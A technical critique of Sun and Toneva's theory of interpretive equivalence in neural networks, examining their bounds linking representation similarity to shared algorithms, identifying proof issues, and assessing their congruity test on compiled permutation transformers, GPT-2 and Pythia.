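Even when its conditions hold exactly, the linear identifiability theorem constrains only the final embedding as a function of the input, and any circuit could compute that function. Suppose P and Q each use their sum a+b+c as a one-number final embedding. Each then chooses between the tokens "high" and "low", whose unembeddings are 1 and 0. P and Q give equal probabilities on every input, and their embeddings agree, as the theorem requires. But P still computes the sum from its a+b unit, and Q from its b+c unit.

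A similar theorem for earlier layers would at least narrow down the steps in between. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate representations as an open problem. Braun and colleagues' results suggest that such a theorem would have to assume something about the weights or the training, in addition to the outputs.

Sun and Toneva come close to making this assumption when they require accurate linear maps between every layer and the output, in both directions. If two models meet this requirement and have equal outputs, we can use linear maps to go from any layer of the first model to the output, and from there to any layer of the second. Linear regression would then find a close match at every layer, unless combining the maps magnified their errors. P and Q fail the requirement because nobody can recover a, b and c from their sum. An assessor can check how well the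 output predicts each layer before treating a match there as evidence about the mechanism.

Sun and Toneva's representation distance also includes the final layer, which can dominate the distance if its activations are large. An assessor can recompute the distance without that layer, and perhaps without the last few layers too, since the residual stream may already hold most of the final vector in those layers.

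## Applying the bounds that link similarity to equivalence

Sun and Toneva build this two-way prediction between layers and output into their definition of a representation. An (L, δ)-representation is a chain of L layers, in which each layer depends only on the one before it and the last layer is the model's output, h. For every layer vₖ there must be linear maps Aₖ and Bₖ such that

‖Aₖvₖ − h‖ < δ, ‖Bₖh − vₖ‖ < δ, ‖Aₖ‖ ≤ 1 and ‖Bₖ‖ ≤ 1.

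Aₖ predicts the output from the layer, and Bₖ predicts the layer from the output. Neither map may lengthen a vector. The two models compared can differ in their number of layers and in their value of δ.

Two theorems relate the representation distance, d_repr, to d_interp, the distance between two interpretations' sets of implementations. Main Result 1 gives an upper bound on d_interp. If this bound is small, an assessor can conclude that the interpretations are nearly equivalent. Main Result 2 gives a lower bound, and the interpretations must differ if it is above zero. Both proofs rely on Lemma G.3, which follows from the definition of a representation and doesn't involve circuits or interpretations.

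### Similar outputs force similar representations

Suppose the outputs of two models, h₁ and h₂, differ by less than Δ on the task, and their representations, R₁ and R₂, have errors δ₁ and δ₂. Lemma G.3 states that

d_repr(R₁, R₂) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

The proof predicts one model's activations from the other's, using the outputs as an intermediate step. Let H₁ and H₂ be the two models' activations, concatenated across all layers.

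1. Predict h₁ from H₁ by averaging the predictions from the individual layers. The error is at most δ₁.
2. Use h₁ in place of h₂. This adds an error of at most Δ.
3. Predict every layer of H₂ from h₂ with the second model's B maps. This adds at most δ₂.

The B maps can't lengthen a vector, so they don't magnify the errors from the first two steps, and the total error is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The same argument works from H₂ to H₁.

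If δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the representation distance can't exceed 0.25, even if the two models use unrelated algorithms. Because the last layer is the output, we can read h₁ from it with no error and skip the first step, which lowers the limit to max(δ₁, δ₂) + Δ = 0.15.

The lemma depends on how we measure the length of the joined vector. The proof uses the greatest length of any single layer's part. With ordinary Euclidean length, errors of δ in each of twelve layers add up to √12 · δ, or about 3.5δ. An assessor who measures δ one layer at a time but pools all the layers to measure d_repr could therefore get a distance that seems to violate the lemma.

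### Can the output recover the early layers?

The hardest requirement for a transformer to meet is probably that the output must predict the early layers. A network normally discards information as it computes its answer, and no map can recover details of an early layer that the output no longer contains. Sun and Toneva don't report δ for any of their models, so an assessor would have to measure it. The checks below are proposals that follow from the definition.

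The quickest check takes two inputs with the same output and measures the distance between their activations at some layer, without fitting a map. Any map from the output must make the same prediction for both inputs, so its error on at least one of them is at least half that distance. Network P from earlier gives the output 1 on both (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1). Its first layer holds 1, 1, −1, 2, 0 on the first input and −1, 1, 1, 0, 2 on the second. These vectors are 4 apart, so if δ limits the error on every input, it must be at least 2. For comparison, each vector is only about 2.65 long.

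In a language model, one could look for prompts that end in different words but lead to almost the same predictions. If the outputs are a small distance t apart, the activations can't be more than 2δ + t apart. Prompts whose last words differ are a good test because the earliest layers at the last position mostly hold information about the last word.

Another quick check is whether the size of every layer's activations is within δ of the size of the output, as it must be if neither map can lengthen a vector. Raw activations are likely to fail this check because each layer adds to the residual stream, which usually makes it grow with depth. The assessor can rescale each layer's activations to the size of the output, as long as every other quantity in the theorem uses the same scale.

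If a model passes both checks, the assessor can fit the maps, keeping their norms within the limit, and measure the errors on held-out inputs. δ is the largest error over all layers and both directions, so a good result in one direction isn't enough. The tuned lens, a method that Sun and Toneva cite, trains a map from each layer of a language model to its final prediction, so it tests the A maps but not the B maps.

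The choice of token positions also affects δ. In indirect-object identification, the last token before the answer is usually "to", so the earliest layers vary little at that position and almost any map can predict them. At the positions of the names, the early layers vary with the names, so a map from the output can predict them only if the output contains enough information to recover them. The smallest GPT-2's final vector has 768 numbers, so its output scores vary in at most 768 independent directions. The vectors at fifteen positions have 11,520 numbers per layer. Unless those numbers vary in far fewer directions on the task, a linear map from the output can't recover them all.

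Defining the output more narrowly makes recovery harder. If an assessor compares only the scores of the two names, a linear map from the output can predict variation in at most two directions. A yes-or-no task is no better, because the output carries almost no information about which input produced it.

### The other assumptions

Besides δ₁ and δ₂, the theorems need the following:

- **Output gap, Δ.** The two models' outputs must differ by less than Δ on the task.
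- **Lipschitz map, ρ₁.** This map turns the first model's circuit into its representation. A small change to the circuit must cause at most a proportionate change in the representation: d_repr(R, R′) ≤ Lip(ρ₁) · d(F, F′).
- **Distillation map, Φ.** The distance d between two circuits depends only on the activations that Φ selects or summarises.
- **Recovery error, ω.** A map Ψ, which never increases the distance between two vectors, must recover what Φ measures from the representation with an error below ω. If two representations are close according to d_repr, their values under Ψ must be at least as close.
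- **One well-behaved implementation, F\*.** At least one implementation of the second interpretation on the first model's variables must have a representation with error below δ₁.

Main Result 1 uses all of these except the Lipschitz condition. Main Result 2 needs only the output gap and the Lipschitz map.

The output gap is easy to measure if both models use the same vocabulary. One should first subtract each model's average score on each input, because adding the same number to every score changes Δ but not the probabilities. GPT-2 and Pythia split text into tokens differently, so a comparison has to use tokens they share, such as the two names. Restricting the output this way could make Δ smaller, but it makes δ larger.

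For a transformer, ρ₁ can add up what the components write to the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, the last layer's vector is the sum of 157 parts: the embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If d is the Euclidean length of the differences in all these parts taken together, the sum can change by at most √157 times d, so a Lipschitz constant of √157, or about 12.5, is enough.

That calculation assumes that d measures every part. Leaving unused components out of d can keep compression finite, but those components still write to the residual stream. Changing one of them can change the representation while d stays at zero, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. To get one, the assessor would also have to remove those components from the representation by subtracting what they wrote.

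The analyst chooses Φ, which could be the outputs of the ten heads in the part-of-speech circuit. To estimate ω, the analyst can fit a map from the residual stream to those outputs and measure its error on held-out inputs. The residual stream contains the heads' outputs only as a sum, so the outputs of two heads in the same layer may be hard to separate.

The condition on Ψ can rule out a small ω even when d_repr between two circuits is zero. Suppose one circuit stores a value x in a unit, and another stores −x and corrects the sign at the next step. A linear map can flip signs, so d_repr between them can be zero, and Ψ must then give the same result for both. If x is 1 and Φ measures the unit's raw value, Ψ has to approximate both 1 and −1 with one number. The best choice is 0, so ω has to be more than 1. The same problem arises if one circuit's activations are a rotation of the other's.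 The condition can hold with a small ω only if Φ ignores such differences or the circuits compared don't have them.

Rescaling can also increase ω. If we divide a layer by ten to match the size of the output, values of 5 and −5 become 0.5 and −0.5. Ψ can't move these values further apart, so it can't restore the original difference of 10, and ω is at least 4.5. To avoid this, Φ has to measure the rescaled values.

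The implementation F\* is the hardest to check without interpreting the second model. Sun and Toneva need it because ρ₁ is designed for the first model's circuit and could discard everything that matters in another implementation. One could train the first architecture to reproduce the second model's outputs, but equal outputs leave the hidden layers largely unconstrained, as the previous section showed, so the trained network could have an entirely different mechanism from the second model's.

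### Deriving the upper bound

The proof of Main Result 1 starts from one pair of circuits, one from each set, and extends the result to all the others. This is the purpose of Lemma G.2. For any sets S₁ and S₂ with members F and G, the lemma gives

d_H(S₁, S₂) ≤ diameter(S₁) + diameter(S₂) + d(F, G).

To see why, let F′ be any circuit in S₁. The distance from F′ to F is at most the diameter of S₁, and the distance from F to G is d(F, G). F′ is therefore no further from S₂ than the diameter of S₁ plus d(F, G). The same argument, starting from a circuit in S₂, uses the diameter of S₂.

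The diameters of the two sets of implementations are the compressions, κ₁ and κ₂. Sun and Toneva take the first model's own circuit as F and the well-behaved implementation F\* as G, which gives

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d(F, F\*).

They now have to replace d(F, F\*) with quantities that involve the representations. Let R\* be the representation of F\*. Replacing each circuit's measured activations with the values recovered by Ψ costs ω per circuit, and the recovered values can't be further apart than the representations:

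d(F, F\*) ≤ 2ω + d_repr(R₁, R\*).

Since the assessor doesn't have R\*, the proof makes a detour through the second model's representation, R₂:

d_repr(R₁, R\*) ≤ d_repr(R₁, R₂) + d_repr(R₂, R\*).

Lemma G.3 limits the last term to δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. Adding everything up gives Main Result 1:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr(R₁, R₂) + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

The last step requires the output of F\* to be within Δ of the second model's output, which the stated assumptions don't quite guarantee. An interpretation's output may differ by up to η from the output of each circuit that implements it, so F\* and the second model can differ by up to 2η. The requirement is met if F\* reproduces either model's output exactly, or if 2η is no larger than Δ.

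Suppose both compressions are 0.2, ω is 0.05, δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.1, Δ is 0.05 and the representation distance is 0.15.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Compressions, κ₁ + κ₂ | 0.40 |
| Recovery error, 2ω | 0.10 |
| Representation distance | 0.15 |
| Errors of the linear maps, δ₁ + δ₂ | 0.20 |
| Output gap, Δ | 0.05 |
| Upper bound on d_interp | 0.90 |

Implementations of the same interpretation are at most 0.2 apart, so a bound of 0.90 allows the two sets to be quite separate. If we compare the first model with itself, the bound is still 0.70, even though the representation distance, the output gap and the true distance are all zero.

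The bound is always at least κ₁ + κ₂, so it can't prove that two interpretations are exactly equivalent unless both compressions are zero. If an assessor estimates compression from a sample of implementations, the largest distance in the sample may be smaller than the true compression, which would make the calculated bound too low.

### Deriving the lower bound

Main Result 2 starts from the assumption that the interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent. The second interpretation must then have an implementation F′, on the first model's variables, within ε of the first model's circuit. Let R′ be the representation of F′ under ρ₁. By the Lipschitz condition,

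d_repr(R₁, R′) ≤ Lip(ρ₁) · ε.

The proof now connects R′ to the second model. A linear map takes R′ to R₁ with an error of at most Lip(ρ₁) · ε, another takes R₁ to h₁ with an error of δ₁, and h₁ is within Δ of h₂. We can also go from h₂ back to R′ with the same total error. R′ is therefore a representation of h₂ with error Lip(ρ₁) · ε + δ₁ + Δ. Since R₂ also represents h₂, Lemma G.3 gives

d_repr(R′, R₂) ≤ Lip(ρ₁) · ε + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

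The distance from R₁ to R₂ is at most the distance from R₁ to R′ plus the distance from R′ to R₂. Sun and Toneva give the total as

d_repr(R₁, R₂) ≤ (Lip(ρ₁) + 1) · ε + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ,

which they rearrange into

ε ≥ [d_repr(R₁, R₂) − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)] / (Lip(ρ₁) + 1).

The proof adds two distances incorrectly. Each contributes Lip(ρ₁) · ε, so their sum has a factor of 2 · Lip(ρ₁), but the theorem has Lip(ρ₁) + 1. With a Lipschitz constant of 12.5, the factor is 25 instead of 13.5. The printed inequality is still true, but for a reason that makes the theorem much less useful.

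### The lower bound excludes nothing

We can apply Lemma G.3 directly to R₁ and R₂, without assuming anything about their interpretations. It gives d_repr(R₁, R₂) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the numerator of the lower bound is never positive. In the example, the numerator is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. Main Result 2 then shows only that ε is at least some negative number, which is true of any distance.

The theorem's necessary condition can't rule out equivalence, because any two models that meet the theorem's assumptions satisfy it, whether or not their interpretations are equivalent. The condition was supposed to show that interpretations can't be equivalent if their models' representations are too different. This conclusion is a deduction from the printed proofs, and Sun and Toneva don't discuss it. They describe their results as "necessary and sufficient conditions" in the abstract in the conference proceedings,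 but list only "bounds on congruity" in the conference slides.

A positive lower bound is a sign that the theorem doesn't apply to the measurements used to calculate it. In the example, a representation distance of 0.40 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 would give ε ≥ 0.075, and someone might conclude that the interpretations differ. But the other measurements rule out a distance of 0.40. Either one of the estimates is wrong, perhaps because the maps fit the sampled inputs too closely, or the assessor measured lengths in different ways.

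The problem comes from requiring the output to predict every layer. Differences between the two models' algorithms can then affect the layers only as much as δ allows.

### How much similarity adds to the upper bound

Lemma G.3 also limits how much similarity can contribute to the upper bound. In the example, the representation distance must be between 0 and 0.25, so the printed bound must be between 0.75, when the representations match perfectly, and 1.00. Compression accounts for 0.40 of the 0.75, and the rest comes from the recovery error, the errors of the linear maps and the output gap.

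Even this range overstates the role of similarity, because the proof doesn't need the detour through R₂. F\* and the first model's circuit both have representations with error δ₁. If their outputs are within Δ of each other, as they are when F\* reproduces either model's output exactly, Lemma G.3 gives d_repr(R₁, R\*) ≤ 2δ₁ + Δ directly. The bound becomes

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + 2δ₁ + Δ,

and the representation distance between the two models no longer appears in it.

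The compression terms are also larger than necessary. Each direction in the proof of Lemma G.2 uses only one of the two diameters, and the Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two directed distances. We can therefore replace κ₁ + κ₂ with the larger of κ₁ and κ₂.

| Upper bound in the example | d_repr = 0 | d_repr = 0.15 | d_repr = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Without the detour | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
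| Without the detour, with the larger compression only | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In this example, measuring the similarity of the two models never improves on the bound the assessor can calculate without it. Measuring similarity can still help in the printed version if δ₁ is much larger than δ₂. But if we read the output directly from the last layer, we can replace 2δ₁ with δ₁, and the direct bound is then always at least as good as the printed one. A small exception arises if F\* reproduces the second model's output exactly. With no output gap, going through similarity adds only δ₁ + δ₂ to the bound. With the figures above and the printed form of Lemma G.3, the bound could then fall from 0.75 to 0.70 if the representations match perfectly.

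Networks P and Q have identical activations, but the left-first and right-first interpretations are at least 2 apart under whole-unit alignments. This doesn't contradict the theorem's upper bound because an unused unit gives the left-first interpretation infinite compression. Even if we limited the compression, δ would be at least 2 for each network, so δ₁ + δ₂ alone would be 4 or more.

### When similarity should be informative

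Sun and Toneva read the upper bound as showing that similarity matters most when compression is low, because the representation distance then dominates the bound. At high compression, in their view, neither circuits nor representations reveal much about an interpretation. The intuition is sound, since we learn little about the other implementations by comparing one from each set unless all the implementations of an interpretation are close together.

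The theorem doesn't fully support this reading, though. With zero compression, the printed bound in the example is 0.50, and the representation distance contributes only 0.15 of that. This distance can never be larger than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so it can account for at most half of the part of the bound that doesn't come from compression.

Sun and Toneva did not test the theory at low compression either. They expected substantial compression in their larger test networks. The bounds are weak at high compression, so any evidence that the method can tell algorithms apart in such networks has to come from the experiment.

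They also suggest that steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, is less likely to change the interpretation when the Lipschitz constant is large and the representation distance is small. This doesn't follow from Main Result 2. A large Lipschitz constant makes the lower bound on ε less informative, but ε can still be large.

Sun and Toneva's proposals for improving the theory seem more promising for the upper bound than for the lower one. Tighter alignment classes would reduce compression. If both compressions in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the printed upper bound would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. But the alignment classes don't affect δ, Δ or the representation distance, so the lower bound still wouldn't rule anything out. Sun and Toneva point out that their proofs don't use the structure of the permitted alignments, and they think sharp restrictions on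 those alignments could tighten both bounds significantly. Tightening the lower bound this way would require a different proof.

The non-linear maps suggested for non-linear encodings would probably reduce δ, but they wouldn't fix the lower bound if the same kinds of map also defined the representation distance. Lemma G.3 requires only that composing two permitted maps gives a permitted map and that no permitted map increases the distance between vectors. Any family of non-linear maps with these properties has the same limit of δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

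### What a stronger theorem would need

A useful lower bound has to allow models with similar outputs to have very different representations. The simplest way to do this is to drop the B maps, so that the output no longer has to predict every layer, though every layer must still predict the output. Lemma G.3 then no longer holds, and the proof needs another way to connect the second model to an implementation on the first model's variables.

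One could use a number γ that measures how much the representation of a single interpretation changes from one architecture to another. Suppose R₂ is within γ of the representation of every implementation of the second interpretation on the first model's variables. The proof of Main Result 2 then gives

d_repr(R₁, R₂) ≤ Lip(ρ₁) · ε + γ, and therefore ε ≥ [d_repr(R₁, R₂) − γ] / Lip(ρ₁).

With a representation distance of 0.15, γ = 0.05 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, ε would be at least 0.05. The bound would be positive whenever two models' representations differ by more than the change of architecture can explain. Researchers could estimate γ by building the same known algorithm into several architectures and measuring how far apart their representations are. They would have to limit the effect of unused components, because these could make γ very large.

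The upper bound could use γ too, and would need only one implementation F\* whose representation is within γ of R₂. Counting only the larger compression, the result would be

d_interp ≤ max(κ₁, κ₂) + 2ω + d_repr(R₁, R₂) + γ.

In the example, with γ = 0.05, this comes to 0.50, only slightly below the 0.55 in the table. But the representation distance would now affect the result, because the direct route that avoided it depended on the B maps. A distance of 1 would raise the bound to 1.35.

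Compression would still be a problem, and solving it would require the proof to compare more than one pair of circuits. Suppose we have a sample from each set such that every implementation is within r of a sampled one in its own set, and every sampled implementation has a match within t in the other set. Any implementation is then within r + t of the other set, so d_interp ≤ r + t. The sampling gap r replaces compression in the bound and shrinks as the samples cover the sets more thoroughly. For example, if r = 0.05 and t = 0.1, d_interp is at most 0.15, however large the compressions are. But r is hard to determine, because a sample doesn't show which kinds of implementation are missing from it.

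## Running the congruity test

The bounds can't show whether two real models share an interpretation, so the case for relying on representations rests mainly on Sun and Toneva's experiments. Their test compares altered copies of two models instead of estimating the terms in the bounds. It counts how often a copy's representations are closer to those of another copy of the same model than to those of a copy of the other model. If the representations can't be used to tell which copies came from the same model, Sun and Toneva call the two models congruent.

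### The algorithm

The researcher starts with two models, h₁ and h₂, and a set of inputs from the task. Each round has four steps:

1. Make two variants of h₁ and two of h₂ by altering components that the model's behaviour on the task does not depend on.
2. Run the variants on the inputs and record their representations: R₁ and R₁′ for the first model, R₂ and R₂′ for the second.
3. Score 1 if d_repr(R₁, R₁′) ≤ d_repr(R₁, R₂), and 0 otherwise.
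4. Score 1 if d_repr(R₂, R₂′) ≤ d_repr(R₂, R₁), and 0 otherwise.

After many rounds, p₁ is the average score from step 3 and p₂ is the average score from step 4. The result is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two models have the same set of implementations and the researcher samples both in the same way, R₁′ and R₂ are interchangeable, so each is closer to R₁ about half the time. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, congruity is 1 − |1 − 1| = 1. If two variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to the other model's variants, p₁ = p₂ = 1 and congruity is 1 − |2 − 1| = 0. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.75, congruity is 0.5.

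The test needs no threshold for how small a distance must be, because it only compares distances with each other. The activations still need rescaling first, because a large difference in scale between the models would push congruity towards 0.

By altering unused components, the test can distinguish some networks that a direct comparison cannot. Networks P and Q have identical first layers, but P uses only its units c and a+b, while Q uses only a and b+c. We can make variants of P by giving its three unused units the values they have on another, randomly chosen input, and make variants of Q the same way. Let a, b and c each be 1 or −1 at random, and let errors be root mean squares over many inputs.

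Two variants of P are then 2 apart, because a linear map can predict the two units that P uses but not the three scrambled ones, whose variances add up to 4. A variant of P is at least √5, or about 2.24, from a variant of Q, because c and a+b no longer determine a and b+c exactly, which adds at least 1 to the squared error. The distances are the same from Q's side, so p₁ = p₂ = 1 and congruity is 0.

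### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once.

| | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sort the list, subtract neighbouring numbers, and check that all the differences are equal |
| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's position to it, and check that all the results are equal |
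| 3 | Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbouring numbers, and check that all the sums are equal |
| 4 | Sort, and check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Check whether any two numbers are equal, add neighbouring numbers, and check whether the sums are equal |
| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, and check for repeats |

They describe the first four as based on sorting and the last two as based on counting. They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. One type of instruction changes each position in the list separately, as an MLP does. The other selects which positions to read and averages their values, as an attention head does. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), can therefore turn a RASP program into a working transformer.

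Compiled transformers contain only the parts that the program needs, and their weights look nothing like those of a trained network. To get more realistic variants, Sun and Toneva used a training method from InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues (2024). The method starts with a randomly initialised transformer that has at least as many layers and heads as the compiled one, then trains it to respond to patches as the compiled one does. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each algorithm, with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer, and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers per token. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would be hard to tell them apart by their answers alone.

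Congruity was high when both sets of variants came from the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. If p₁ + p₂ is at least 1, variants of the same algorithm were closer in about 79% of comparisons at a congruity of 0.43, and in more than 99% at 0.01.

The figure of 0.43 may overstate how similar the different sorting algorithms are. Sun and Toneva describe it as the average over a four-by-four block of results, whose diagonal compares each algorithm with itself. If the average includes those four scores and each is close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is about 0.24. This would still be well above 0.01, which supports their suggestion that congruity can measure degrees of similarity.

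The main weakness of this experiment is that all 100 variants of an algorithm are derived from one compiled transformer. Training pushes the variants towards that transformer's internal variables, so they may resemble each other partly because of their shared origin. A useful control would be to write two different RASP programs for the same algorithm, compile both, and check whether congruity is still high between variants of one program and variants of the other.

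The experiment also doesn't provide a cut-off for other models, so an assessor who gets a score of 0.5 for two language models can't tell from it whether they share an interpretation. Sun and Toneva take "the two models do not share an interpretation" as the null hypothesis and use 20 bootstrap samples to calculate a 95% confidence interval for congruity. But models with different interpretations have no single expected score, as the gap between the two groups shows.

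### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva's second experiment used indirect-object identification because other researchers had already found circuits for it in several models. According to Sun and Toneva, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia models of all sizes use a consistent circuit that differs from GPT-2's. This circuit has more components in larger Pythia models, but its interpretation stays the same. A good test should therefore separate the models into two groups by family, regardless of size.

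Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by patching attention heads outside the circuit with values from a copy of each sentence in which the two names were swapped. In the smallest GPT-2, the circuit includes head 1 in layer 0, head 11 in layer 4 and head 9 in layer 6. They used 200 sentences to measure the distances.

Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. The models had between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters, so the test did not merely group them by size. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than the rest: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva could not explain this but suggested that the models may have similar name-mover heads, which copy a name from the sentence to the output.

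The grouping agrees with the earlier circuit analyses, but it would look the same if the test only detected which family a model belongs to. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and tokenizer as well as in their circuits. The experiment also includes only one pair of different GPT-2 models. Separating the two explanations would require models from the same family that use different circuits, or models from different families that use the same circuit.

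The variants also depend on circuits that were known in advance. In a new case, the assessor would have to find the unused heads by patching, and any errors at that stage would affect the score. The experiment therefore tests the comparison step more than the whole procedure.

### What patched copies can tell us

The definition of interpretive equivalence covers every implementation, including networks trained independently. Sun and Toneva describe the intuition in their conference slides, which is that if two models share an interpretation, appropriate perturbations can make one look like the other. In theory, an intervention can turn a network into any other network with the same variables by replacing every function in it. Patching unused heads changes far less. All ten copies of GPT-2 small have the same weights, and no such patch could turn one of them into a GPT-2 small trained from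 a different random starting point.

This makes a low score hard to interpret. Two independently trained models could implement the same algorithm and still be further from each other than each is from its own patched copies, in which case p₁ and p₂ would both be 1 and congruity would be 0. In the permutation experiment, the variants had different weights and architectures, so variants of the same algorithm could differ much more than patched copies do. The test's success in that experiment therefore doesn't show that ten patched copies are a good substitute for such variants.

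The high scores within families are more impressive for the same reason. Variants of one Pythia model were often no closer to each other than to variants of another Pythia model with different weights. The models may represent this task in the same way, or patching many heads at once may spread each model's variants so far apart that differences between models matter less. An assessor could test the second explanation by repeating the comparison with different numbers of patched heads.

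Noise is a third explanation for high congruity. If random error decides which of two distances is larger, each comparison is equally likely to go either way. Both p₁ and p₂ are then 0.5, and congruity is 1, the best possible score, even though the comparisons contain no information about the models. Too little data can therefore look like a match, whereas in most statistical tests it gives an inconclusive result.

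Overfitting is a concern because the 32 layers of Pythia-2.8B hold 81,920 numbers for each token position, while the maps were fitted on only 200 sentences. The low score between families shows that the distances were informative for at least some pairs, but the wider models leave more room for overfitting.

A simple check is to shuffle the order of the sentences for one model, using the same new order for both of its variants. The distances within each model stay the same, but the distance between models is now measured on unrelated sentences, so it should increase and congruity should fall to about 0. If congruity stays high, the measure doesn't distinguish related activations from unrelated ones, and the original score means very little.

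### Parts of speech and the next token

The third experiment, described earlier, compares GPT-2's part-of-speech circuit with its next-token predictions. Sun and Toneva took the predictions from 100 sentences in C4, a large collection of web text. Congruity for all tokens together was 0.48, which served as the baseline.

The increase for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks had a medium effect size. Other punctuation and opening brackets also differed significantly from the baseline, but the effect was small (Cohen's d below 0.3). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

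The baseline of 0.48 is higher than the 0.43 within the sorting group, although predicting arbitrary words surely involves more than identifying parts of speech. Both sides of the baseline comparison are GPT-2, so much of the 0.48 may come from their shared weights. The increases above the baseline are more informative than the scores themselves.

Even these increases don't show that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that a one-layer transformer can predict a closing bracket with a skip-trigram, a rule that combines the current token with one earlier token, so they expect that the prediction doesn't require understanding the sentence's meaning. But such a rule doesn't require knowing any word's part of speech either. The increase for closing brackets might therefore reflect something simpler that both tasks use, such as attention to an earlier symbol.

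### Newer models

Published congruity scores seem to cover only these old models. Several studies from 2026 compare circuits in newer models, and their results suggest how to design the next congruity test.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) examines five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. It measures how well the circuit for each task performs on the other tasks, and uses the results to group the tasks in each model. The groupings in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98, while those in Llama-3.1-8B correlated with the other models' at only 0.45 to 0.59. Qwen3-1.7B was about as similar to Gemma-2-2B as to the larger Qwen3 models, at 0.70 to 0.76.

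Similar groupings show that similarity between circuits need not follow model families, which the comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia does not show. They don't prove that two models run the same algorithm. But if congruity between Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B were high on a task where a separate analysis had found the same circuit in both, family resemblance could not explain the match. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers circuits for indirect-object identification in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, which could be a starting point.

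Models may also carry out similar steps at different depths. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models, each with about seven billion parameters, on their circuits for 58 grammatical concepts in Python and 57 in Rust. Largely the same concepts had their own circuits in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But Qwen2.5-Coder processed the concepts around layers 17 to 19, and DeepSeek-Coder around layers 6 and 7. Sun and Toneva's distance can accommodate this difference because it joins all the layers.

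*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives less reason to reuse an analysis of one model for another. It reports different circuits in three models with about one billion parameters each. If the same holds for much larger models, researchers would need to analyse each one separately, though some regularities might still carry over within a class of architectures.

The choice of sentences may matter as much as the choice of models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one version of a task often failed on another. The tasks included indirect-object identification, with 42 transfers between versions across three models. For some pairs of versions, though none in arithmetic, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other version.

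A head that is unused for one sentence template may therefore be necessary for another. If an assessor finds the unused heads with one template and runs the congruity test on a mixture of templates, some of the "variants" will no longer do the task in the same way. It is safer to identify unused heads separately for each template and to check that every variant still answers every test sentence correctly.

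### How different models can score 1

Congruity depends only on the sum of p₁ and p₂, so p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 give the same perfect score as p₁ = p₂ = 0.5. Suppose every implementation of one interpretation has the same representation, C, and every implementation of another has C plus an extra part of size t. The extra parts are uncorrelated with C and with each other, and t varies between implementations.

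Two implementations from the first set are at distance 0, while an implementation from the first set and one from the second are at distance t, because nothing in C predicts the extra part, so p₁ = 1. The distance between two implementations from the second set, with extra parts of size t and t′, is the larger of t and t′. This is never smaller than t, the distance from the first of them to C. Sun and Toneva's formal definition of congruity, Definition H.1, counts a comparison only if the distance within the set is strictly smaller, so p₂ = 0. Congruity is therefore 1, although no implementation in the second set has the same representation as those in the first.

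The algorithm uses ≤ where the definition uses <, so it counts ties. Both distances equal t whenever t′ is smaller than t, which happens about half the time, so p₂ and congruity both become 0.5. If all the extra parts had the same size, every comparison in the second set would be a tie, and the definition would give a congruity of 1 while the algorithm would give 0.

Networks P and R have the same problem, even though they share a mechanism. Both use c and a+b, so we can scramble the other three units in each. The scrambled units have a total variance of 4 in P and 3 in R. Two variants of P are 2 apart, two variants of R are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and a variant of P is 2 away from a variant of R. A comparison that starts from a variant of R therefore always scores 1, and one that starts from a variant of P always ties.

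| How a tie counts | C against C plus extra parts | P against R | Two identical networks with no variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Definition H.1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (the algorithm) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One half | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column shows why ties should count as one half. If two networks are identical and their variants have the same representations as the originals, every distance is zero, and both of Sun and Toneva's rules give a congruity of 0. With half-counts, p₁ and p₂ always average 0.5 for identical sets. Exact ties are rare in real activations, but small measurement errors break near-ties roughly at random, which has a similar effect to counting them as one half.

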